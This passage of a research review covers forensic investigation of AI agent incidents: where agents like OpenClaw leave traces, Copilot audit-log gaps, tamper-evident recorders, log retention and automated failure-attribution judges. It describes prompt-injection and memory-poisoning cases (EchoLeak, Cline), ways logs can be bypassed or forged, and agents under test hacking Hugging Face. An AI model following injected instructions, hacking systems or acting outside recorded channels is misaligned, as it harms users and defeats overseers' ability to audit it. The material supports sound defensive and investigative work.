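Real systems keep only some of these records. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. OpenClaw is relatively easy to investigate because it stores most of its data in one hidden folder on the user's computer.

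Gruber and Hilgert read the source code to find out where the program might store data. Then, in a virtual machine, they performed one action at a time, such as installing the program or sending it a message, and saved a copy of the disk after each. They compared consecutive copies to see which files each action had created, changed, renamed or deleted. They filtered out unrelated background changes and checked the remaining files against the inputs they had used.

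They sorted the traces into five classes:

| Class | What it covers | Examples from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How the model reached its decisions | Reasoning text or summaries, changes of model during a session |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and what it could do | Permissions, credentials, backup copies of earlier settings |
| Knowledge | What the agent had stored | Daily memory notes, a profile of the user |
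| Communication | Who contacted the agent, and how | Messages, sender details, uploaded files |
| Actions | What the agent did | Tool calls and results, scheduled tasks |

The session transcript was the richest source. It contains messages, tool calls with their results, and whatever reasoning the model's provider returned. It also records what the agent writes to memory files, so after memory poisoning an investigator may be able to find the session in which the hostile text arrived. Deleting a session does not erase this evidence, because OpenClaw only renames the transcript file. But the transcript does not record changes that a person or another program made directly to a memory file.

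Investigators need to know something about how OpenClaw works to read its transcripts correctly. The main agent can delegate a task to a subagent, whose transcript labels the main agent's instructions as a user's message. An investigator who did not know this could conclude that a person had asked for the harmful action. Transcripts can also include tool calls and reasoning that never appeared on the user's screen, so they do not establish what the user knew.

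Gruber and Hilgert could not recover the model's complete input at each step. OpenClaw assembles this input from its instructions, memory files and the conversation, but does not save the result. It sometimes keeps a list of the files it included, but the list may describe only the latest state. An investigator might therefore find a poisoned note on the disk but be unable to prove that the model received it during the harmful run.

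The model's full reasoning was often unavailable too. OpenClaw saves what the provider returns, and for leading models such as Claude and Gemini, that is a summary and encrypted data the investigator can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they caution that even a model's visible reasoning often omits what influenced its answer.

OpenClaw's runtime logs are especially easy to lose. They can list the tools available to the model during a run, which helps establish what the agent could have done. But OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old whenever logging starts or its settings change. An investigator who restarted the program to see how it worked could destroy this evidence.

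The study covered one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system. It excluded the computer's working memory and network traffic, where some of the missing input might have survived for a while. Even on that system, the same request could leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that the agent never received a request.

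Gruber and Hilgert checked whether the five classes suited other systems by comparing them with earlier studies of ChatGPT's mobile app and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents. All the findings from those studies fitted into the five classes. But the AutoGen study had recovered no reasoning and no structured records of actions, partly because its researchers had not treated these as evidence to look for. A checklist of the classes could prevent such omissions.

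### What Copilot's audit log records

A company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot can't examine Microsoft's servers, so it depends on Microsoft's audit log. Each entry shows who used Copilot, when, and in which application, according to Microsoft's documentation as of February 2026. It also lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, and whether Copilot read, created or modified them. One flag marks any resource in which Microsoft detected an injected instruction. Another marks a user's prompt that appeared to be a jailbreak, an attempt to get around the model's restrictions. The log can also include the model's name and version.

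Microsoft's table of common properties has an identifier for each message, but no field for the text of a prompt or an answer, or for the model's reasoning. This seems to conflict with another Microsoft page, which states that the audit log captures prompts and responses. The log probably points to text stored elsewhere. For agents built in Copilot Studio, for example, Microsoft describes a separate security tool that "attempts to retrieve" the chat text behind a logged event, suggesting that the text is not always available.

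In an attack like EchoLeak, the log could give an investigator a valuable lead by showing that Copilot had read an outsider's email and several confidential files during the same interaction. The injection flag would probably not have helped, because the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier. The investigator would also need the text of Copilot's answer to find out what had leaked, since the stolen data was in the address of an image. Even with that text, the investigator would not have the model's reasoning.

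The log also has smaller gaps. According to an undated Microsoft training page, it does not identify the user's device or cover Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off.

Microsoft keeps the records for 180 days by default, though the period depends on the customer's licence and settings. Under the default, a customer who learned of EchoLeak from the announcement on 11 June 2025 could have searched back only to mid-December 2024. If an attacker had found the flaw a few months before Aim did, the customer would have had no audit records from that time.

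### How to make a log tamper-evident

An attacker who controls an agent may be able to edit logs on the same computer, and a company in a legal dispute may be tempted to edit its own logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that makes later changes detectable. It relies on hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that Pakhomov and Nijkamp used to check their snapshots.

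1. The recorder describes each action in a fixed format. This includes the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also includes the sources the agent had used, the versions of its code and any other agent that had delegated the task.
2. The recorder hashes this description and puts the hash in a short record, together with the hash of the previous record. If someone alters record 40, its hash no longer matches the one in record 41.
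3. After every 100 records, the recorder combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. An auditor can use it to check that a record belongs to the batch with only seven other hashes, and without seeing the other 99 records.
4. The recorder links the batches. If *M<sub>t</sub>* is the single hash for batch *t*, it calculates *R<sub>t</sub>* = *H*(*M<sub>t</sub>*, *R<sub>t−1</sub>*), where *H* is the hash function and *R<sub>t−1</sub>* is the result for the previous batch. A missing batch breaks this sequence.
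5. The recorder publishes *R<sub>t</sub>* on a public blockchain, where the company can't change it later. The content of the log stays private.

To check a record, an auditor repeats these calculations and compares the result with the published value.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The hash chain in step 2 detected 90% of edits and deletions, missing only changes to the last record, which has no later record to expose them. Adding the batches raised detection to 100%. The published values were needed to catch a company that showed two versions of its log to different auditors.

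These detection rates mainly confirm that the program works as the mathematics predicts. The speed and cost figures are more useful to a company deciding whether to use it. The recorder took about 48 microseconds for a typical event. Publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost a projected $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

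The fixed format also made the log easier to search. In one simulated prompt injection, a text search for policy checks in an ordinary log returned 79 events, only one of which was relevant. A search of the recorder's fields returned only that event. The team wrote both the scenario and the searches, so the difference may be smaller in a real investigation.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and storage that prevents overwriting sufficient for an internal audit, without a blockchain. Public commitments are more useful when two companies dispute what an agent did and have not agreed on a neutral record keeper. The company must still preserve the log itself, because nobody can reconstruct an event from its hash.

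### Why an intact log can still be incomplete or wrong

Tamper evidence protects only what reaches the recorder. If the agent acts by a route that bypasses the recorder, or the company drops an event before the recorder receives it, the log will be incomplete but still pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the design's goals. They also warn that an attacker who takes over the computer can add false records, which the system will protect in the same way as true ones.

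*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) applies similar techniques to agents that communicate through Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets independent agents find one another and share tasks. The system seals the records of a run with a digital signature, so an investigator can check them without access to the organisations' live systems.

They tested the system on 240 runs. Half contained a planted problem, such as an agent retrieving a web address that its policy did not allow, and half were harmless. When the system checked only the signature and hashes, all 240 runs passed. That was correct, because nobody had altered the records, but a valid signature and matching hashes do not show that the agent behaved properly. The full system, which also checked the content of the records and the relationships between them, found all 120 problems and raised no false alarms. Each problem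 matched a rule that the team had written in advance, so the test did not measure how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack.

Alshammari and colleagues acknowledge that a valid signature cannot prove that the system captured every relevant event or that the records are true. A signature alone also cannot show that the records are the latest version, so someone could substitute an older set with a valid signature. To guard against this, they recommend comparing the signature with a separate trusted record of the incident.

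A log of tool calls can also leave out necessary details, such as what the attacker's script did in the Cline case or the function calls that Cai and colleagues needed.

The best way to find gaps is to compare records that different people or systems control. Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool calls that appear in OpenClaw's runtime logs but not in its transcripts, since a mismatch could mean someone edited a transcript. A company could also compare an agent's log with its mail server's records. Bargury recovered Cline's hostile issue because a public archive had kept a copy outside the attacker's control.

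As another protection, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that future work could pass all tool calls through a program running in protected hardware, which can prove to an outsider that nobody has modified the program. This would make it harder for a company to switch off the recorder unnoticed, although it would not rule out every other way to evade recording.

### How long to keep full logs

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to store complete activity logs by default for an initial period, and to keep them longer if an investigation becomes necessary. They suggest longer periods for agents that help with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's accounts, or can view dangerous material such as information about weapons. The main argument for complete logs is that nobody knows in advance which part will matter, since a message that looks routine when it arrives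 may later prove to be the source of a leak.

Complete logs are expensive to store and full of private information, and confidentiality agreements may forbid keeping them. Logs can also cause leaks. Apiiro searched for secrets exposed by Claude Code and found some in stored chat transcripts. Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about legal liability discourages companies from documenting incidents in detail.

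Providers set their own limits on how long they keep customers' data. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they stored no such data unless the law required it. Providers can revise these terms, so an investigator needs the version that applied at the time of the incident.

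Keeping logs for 30 days is enough for some incidents. The unauthorised Cline release appeared 20 days after the hostile issue, so the log of the triage agent's run would still have existed. Thirty days is much too short for a flaw like EchoLeak, which became public about five months after its discoverers reported it, or for poisoned memory that takes effect months later.

Zero-retention agreements make incidents harder to investigate. Ezell and colleagues propose strict rules on who is eligible for them, which could reduce some incidents, such as deliberate misuse. But organisations with very sensitive data, such as hospitals, have the strongest reasons to want these agreements, and a leak from one of these organisations could do the most harm. They could keep their own logs, since the agreement only limits what the provider stores, but those logs would include only the parts of the model's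 reasoning that the provider chose to return.

Encryption is a partial compromise. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder can encrypt each event with a different key, so a company could let an auditor read three events out of 1,000 and keep the rest private. This works well if the auditor already knows which events matter. An investigator looking for the source of an injection usually doesn't, and may have to read much of what the agent read. Unencrypted details such as times and tool names would narrow the search but not reveal which email contained the instruction.

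The company could later destroy the keys, which would make the content unreadable but leave the hashes intact. It is uncertain whether this satisfies data-protection law, and the answer depends partly on the jurisdiction. The protection is also weaker if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, because anyone with that key can derive the keys for all the events in it.

Ezell and colleagues want to keep the model's reasoning because it can help explain any of the three kinds of cause in their framework. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may prohibit logging it. These are real obstacles, but for prompt injection the case for keeping reasoning is stronger. AgentTracer was much less accurate without the links it drew from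 recorded reasoning, and a log of actions alone could not show why Copilot obeyed the EchoLeak email.

European law settles part of the dispute for high-risk systems. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) explains that Article 12 of the AI Act requires these systems to record events automatically, and that Article 19 covers retention of the logs. Both articles are postponed until December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and neither is likely to cover most office and coding agents.

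### What investigators can conclude with less access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access and illustrate them with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the assistant's knowledge base, a prompt injection, a model update or weak controls on the transaction tool.

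| Access | Typical investigator | Available evidence | Conclusion in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's developer | Weights and training data, as well as logs | Poisoned training examples led to the behaviour (high confidence) |
| Grey-box | The company using the model | Prompts, logs, stored documents and tool calls | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the recorded policy checks ran as configured (medium confidence) |
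| Black-box | An outside regulator | Inputs, outputs and timing | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in its inputs (low confidence) |

If the regulator has only the product's outputs, it has to query the product repeatedly or study a substitute model that imitates it. Either approach may mislead if the provider has updated the model since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and stored documents that produced it. Copilot's audit log includes a model version, but a customer cannot independently verify it.

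The confidence levels are judgments about an imaginary case, and the ranking of the access levels depends on what caused the incident. White-box access is decisive in that case because the fault lies in the training data. For a prompt injection, the deployment logs could be more useful than the weights, which don't record what email the agent read. A developer that held the weights but had a zero-retention agreement with the customer might learn less about the incident than the customer could. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that investigators often have a mixture of the three levels of access.

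They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears and advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived first. The contents of the AI processor's memory vanish soonest, followed by the assembled input to the model and data in transit. Logs and stored documents last longer, and the weights and training data last longest. A company that discovers a leak will have the short-lived evidence only if someone had arranged to record it, as OpenClaw's missing input illustrates, and the durable evidence usually belongs to the model's developer.

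Outside investigators received unusually broad access after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning. OpenAI supplied some of this material only after the investigators pointed out that their earlier data was incomplete. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded its own investigation process and planned fixes, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the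 agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, apart from this limit and any removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The data still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and there was so much of it that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked for more access in future investigations, so that investigators can run all the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for signs of similar incidents. Victims may get much less access. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' traces, but OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared.

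## How far automated verdicts about causes can be trusted

A long agent run can leave more records than an investigator has time to read. METR's team had this problem after the Hugging Face incident and delegated much of the reading to AI agents. The usual shortcut is to ask a language model, called a judge, which step of a failed run went wrong. The judge's explanation may sound plausible even when wrong, so researchers test judges on runs where they believe they already know the answer.

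### Naming the faulty step

Much of this work started from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025 with 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In each run, annotators marked the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the original tests, language models identified the exact step only about 14% of the time.

Newer models do little better if they simply read the run. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models each run in a single pass. The models found the exact step in 15% to 18% of runs and came within three steps of it in 61% to 73%. An investigator could use such a verdict to choose which part of a log to read first, but it is poor evidence about any one decision.

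DeFA, the team's own method, has the model work out how the steps depend on one another before it chooses the faulty one. In one run, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA linked these steps, compared the table with the second agent's reading of it and correctly blamed step 16.

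The labels in Who&When depend on the annotators' judgment. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, July 2026) instead labels errors that were planted on purpose. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and introduces one error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the result only if the error made the run fail. The dataset has 12,326 failed runs, each labeled with the step, the responsible agent and the kind of error.

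Deng and colleagues tested the same three models on 300 of the text runs. The ranges in the table cover all three.

| Method | Exact step, Who&When | Exact step, Who&When Pro | Kind of error, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole run at once | 15–18% | 68–72% | 26–28% |
| Read one step at a time | 22–27% | 66–72% | 24–28% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 76–80% | 34–41% |

A model that reads the whole run at once scores about four times as high on Who&When Pro as on Who&When, so a judge's accuracy means little without the name of the benchmark. The last column matters more for repairs, because a judge that finds the right step but labels an invented fact as a badly formed tool call will lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

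### Searching a long record

Runs in Who&When Pro average only 7.5 steps, so a random guess would find the right step more than one time in eight. Records of real incidents can be far longer. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main difficulty in a long record is finding the evidence, because judges tend to settle early on a plausible explanation and leave the rest of the record unread.

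The team collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, compared with 2,400 for the Who&When runs they used. Human annotators labelled the first error that had consequences in each run. The judge could open any file in the record. After the judge gave its first verdict, the team told it three times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not examined, a procedure they call Continual Search. In a control version, they only asked the judge to reconsider.

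The verdicts were scored with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.471 to 0.608 with Continual Search, but only to 0.479 in a control that simply asked it to think again. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 in both versions, so the instruction to search further gave it no advantage. Opus also gained nothing on the longest third of the records, where an investigator would most want help.

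On short runs, repeated questioning made verdicts worse, with GPT-5.5's score on Who&When falling from 0.516 to 0.437. Raj and colleagues explain that the judge had already read nearly everything, so further prompts only pushed it to change its answer. An investigator who keeps asking a judge whether it is sure may therefore get a different verdict without any new evidence.

Taking a majority vote did not help either. On another benchmark, the majority of four Opus verdicts scored 0.430, while a single verdict scored 0.482. The four verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct.

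Judges must also decide whether the agent was at fault at all. In some of the 50 long runs, the test was defective. Opus recognised only 5% of these cases at first and 50% after one more round of searching, with no false alarms. *Verifying the Verifiers* found the opposite bias in weaker judges, which tended to blame the task for the agent's failures. Its best judge could run code and tests as well as read the log. That judge's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.833, close to the 0.929 between human annotators. Both results suggest that a judge should be able to check its explanation against evidence beyond the transcript.

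### Why tracing injections looks easier

Judges score well below the 94% accuracy that Yao and colleagues reported for AgentTracer in locating injection points. These results are not comparable, because AgentTracer starts from a tool call that someone has already identified as suspicious. A judge in Who&When is told only that the run failed, and the mistake it has to find may look like ordinary work.

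The labels also differ. Yao and colleagues used logs of successful benchmark attacks, so they already knew where the hostile text had entered. A label in Who&When is an opinion about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The high accuracy for injections is therefore no reason to trust a judge's explanation of a leak when nobody has established that there was an injection.

### How a benchmark can mislead

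Planting errors makes the right answer certain, but it can also make the answer recognisable for the wrong reasons. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and had it read each step of a Who&When Pro run in isolation. In one run, an agent declared a book ready to put away before it had found the book. A reader has to know that an earlier step had failed to find the book to see the mistake, but the classifier picked the right answer without access to that step.

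It picked the right answer in all 311 runs of that agent system, while GPT-4.1 did so in 58.8%. In another system, it was right in 95% of 3,276 runs. The planted errors evidently had a recognisable style. In the first system, the agent's recorded reasoning also nearly always stopped at the planted error, which was a cruder clue.

Judges trained on these labels learned that clue. Xu and Gao trained two small open models, which scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of general-purpose models without this training fell by at most nine. Choosing a judge by benchmark score would therefore have meant picking the one most likely to fail on a real log.

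A method that beats another on planted errors can do worse on natural ones. On a benchmark that mixes the two, a similar word classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% overall. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Most of the natural failures came from a different kind of task, which may explain part of the gap.

The position of the error can also make it easy to guess. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports that always naming the last step as the error is right about 49% of the time on its selection from Who&When Pro. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that the same rule was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, which included simulated customer-service runs. In most of those runs the agent had given up, and by convention the label marked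 the point where it stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did hardly better than chance.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. This is especially relevant to data leaks, because a judge that has learned to favour the end of a run will tend to blame the call that sent the data, even if the agent made the decisive mistake much earlier.

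Human labels can also miss the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined the 58 Who&When runs from hand-built agent systems. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the run. The experiment's script then usually printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The benchmark's annotators nevertheless attributed these failures to agents, most often the web-browsing agent. An agent may have made a mistake before the crash, but an automated judge that correctly blamed the script would be scored as wrong.

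*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a failed run often has several reasonable explanations, and that earlier judges scored poorly largely because benchmarks accept only one. If so, judges may be better than their scores on Who&When suggest, but an investigator would still have to choose among the explanations.

A benchmark can also mislead people looking for patterns in attacks. In ActBench, service responses carried the hostile content in most successful attacks, but also in most of the test tasks. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared service responses with local files, the adjusted odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 would mean no difference. The interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so service responses could have been more or less dangerous than local files.

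The records were also uneven. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could identify the agent's first contact with the hostile content in 97% of the service-response cases but only 69% of the others, just under the minimum they had set. Investigations of real incidents could be distorted in the same way. If email leaves better records than local files, investigators will trace more attacks to email even if both are equally dangerous.

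### Whether influence shows fault

Even if a method correctly finds that an email caused a tool call, the email may still be benign, because agents read outside content in order to act on it.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to separate the information in outside content from its power to give orders. AttriGuard is a defence that checks each tool call before it goes ahead:

1. The agent proposes a call as usual.
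2. A second language model rewrites what the agent has read from outside. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into reports, so an order to send a file becomes a statement that the text calls for sending it.
3. The agent decides again, with the same record of its past actions but the rewritten content.
4. If the agent makes an identical call, AttriGuard lets the original through. If the agent no longer uses that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If only the details differ, another model decides whether the call fits the user's task.

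The idea behind the test is a quantity that He and colleagues call the control effect. For a call *c*, it is

log *p*(*c*) − log *p*<sub>0</sub>(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of the call with the original content and *p*<sub>0</sub>(*c*) is the probability when the content can inform the agent but not steer it. If an agent forwards a file with probability 0.8 in the first situation and 0.02 in the second, the effect is the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.7. An effect near zero means that the user's request and the facts in the content were enough to produce the call. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a single rerun as a rough substitute. An investigator with a recorded call could repeat the rerun many times and estimate the effect properly.

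He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. It stopped all the standard attacks on four models. Without it, those attacks succeeded about 17% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% against Llama 3.3 70B. When there was no attack, AttriGuard raised the share of tasks Gemini completed from 58% to 67% but lowered Llama's from 60% to 54%.

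The team also simulated attackers who knew how the defence worked and could make 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attackers succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama. The same procedure defeated the other defences in 25% to 82% of cases.

AttriGuard does not cover attacks that need no tool call, so it would not cover EchoLeak, in which Copilot leaked the data in its answer. It also excludes cases where users hand the decision to outside content, as when they ask the agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. He et al. assume that attackers cannot change the user's request or the system prompt. In the Cline case, the scaffolding had put the hostile title directly into the prompt, so an unadapted AttriGuard would have treated the title as trusted.

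Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, object to treating influence as a sign of wrongdoing. In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The agent can't make the payment without that number, so the tool's output has to influence the transfer. But the user chose the recipient, and the tool has no authority to change that choice.

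Twenty-four sets of matched cases test whether defences can distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones. In each set, the user authorises an action, and the value it needs comes from the user in one version and from a legitimate tool in another. A third version replaces the action with an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice.

The team first tested a score modelled on another defence, CausalArmor. The score compares how much the user's request and the outside content each supported the agent's action, measured by removing them in turn. The lower the score, the more the action looks like an attack. Two models, Llama and Gemma, calculated the scores.

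| Change between matched cases | Average change, Llama | Average change, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate tool supplies the value instead of the user | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| The action becomes unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |

The harmless change moved the score about twice as far as the change that mattered. Unauthorised actions did score worse on average, but a cutoff that cleared every authorised action would have caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. CausalArmor's code was not available, so the team rebuilt the score from its published description, and the original may behave somewhat differently.

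Ahad and colleagues then put authorised and unauthorised calls through AttriGuard, 240 times each.

| Result | Authorised calls | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the rerun and passed automatically | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the second model for review | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked after review | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 | 87 |

AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised calls and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The interval for the difference runs from a block rate 36 points higher for authorised calls to one 15 points higher for unauthorised calls, so the test does not show that AttriGuard blocked unauthorised calls more often. The review blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised calls never reached the review, because the agent had made the same calls in the rerun.

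These results do not refute He and colleagues' claim that AttriGuard is a good defence. Ahad and colleagues designed their matched cases to isolate one difficulty, and the cases do not show how often it arises in practice. When they ran agents from start to finish on 14 tasks that were more natural and included conflicting outside text, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 runs to 2.

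The results are a stronger objection to using such a test in an investigation than to using it as a defence. A company may accept a defence that sometimes blocks legitimate calls because it also stops attacks. An investigator who makes the same mistake blames a sender or tool that did not cause the loss, and may stop looking for the real cause.

Influence is still useful evidence. If the agent would have sent the file without the suspicious email, the email is a poor explanation for the leak. If the email did cause the agent to send it, the investigator also has to establish whether the user or the organisation had allowed the email's sender to direct that action. AgentTracer tries to do this by comparing each step with the user's request, but a vague request may not show what the user allowed. A user who told the agent to "deal with" an email has arguably authorised some of what its sender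 asks for, and measuring the model cannot determine how much.

### What evidence from real incidents would settle the matter

Researchers staged most of the failures and attacks in these tests. The Cline case offers one check against a real incident. Bargury's AI tool correctly identified the malicious issue and the account behind it, but its draft report also listed the researcher who had reported the flaw as a suspect.

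A proper test would need complete logs from many real incidents whose causes investigators had established without relying on a judge, for example from an attacker's own messages, a mail server's records, or reruns with a replay certificate. It would also need a record of what each user and organisation had permitted, preferably made before the incident, because people may remember their instructions differently after a loss. The test should include leaks without an attacker and ordinary runs in which a legitimate tool supplied something the agent needed.

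The judges and influence tests would then produce their verdicts without access to the established causes. Resolving the disagreement between He and Ahad would depend on comparing how often an influence test flagged hostile calls with how often it flagged legitimate calls that relied on outside information. If it flagged hostile calls far more often, investigators could treat a positive result as a reason to suspect the source. If the two rates were close, as in the matched cases, a positive result would show only that the agent had used what it read.

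Testing a judge on fifty incidents would give only a rough estimate of its accuracy. If it were right about 40 of them, its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between 67% and 89%. Researchers would need more cases to compare its performance on injections, poisoned memory and the agent's own errors.

The test should also report false alarms on ordinary runs, because companies may use the same tools to search for incidents nobody has noticed. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an injection, and a tool detects 95% of injections but wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs. In 100,000 runs, it would find 95 of the 100 injections and raise 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than one in 20 of its alerts would be right. An alert is more likely to be right when the investigator starts from a confirmed leak, but the agent may still have leaked the data without any attacker.
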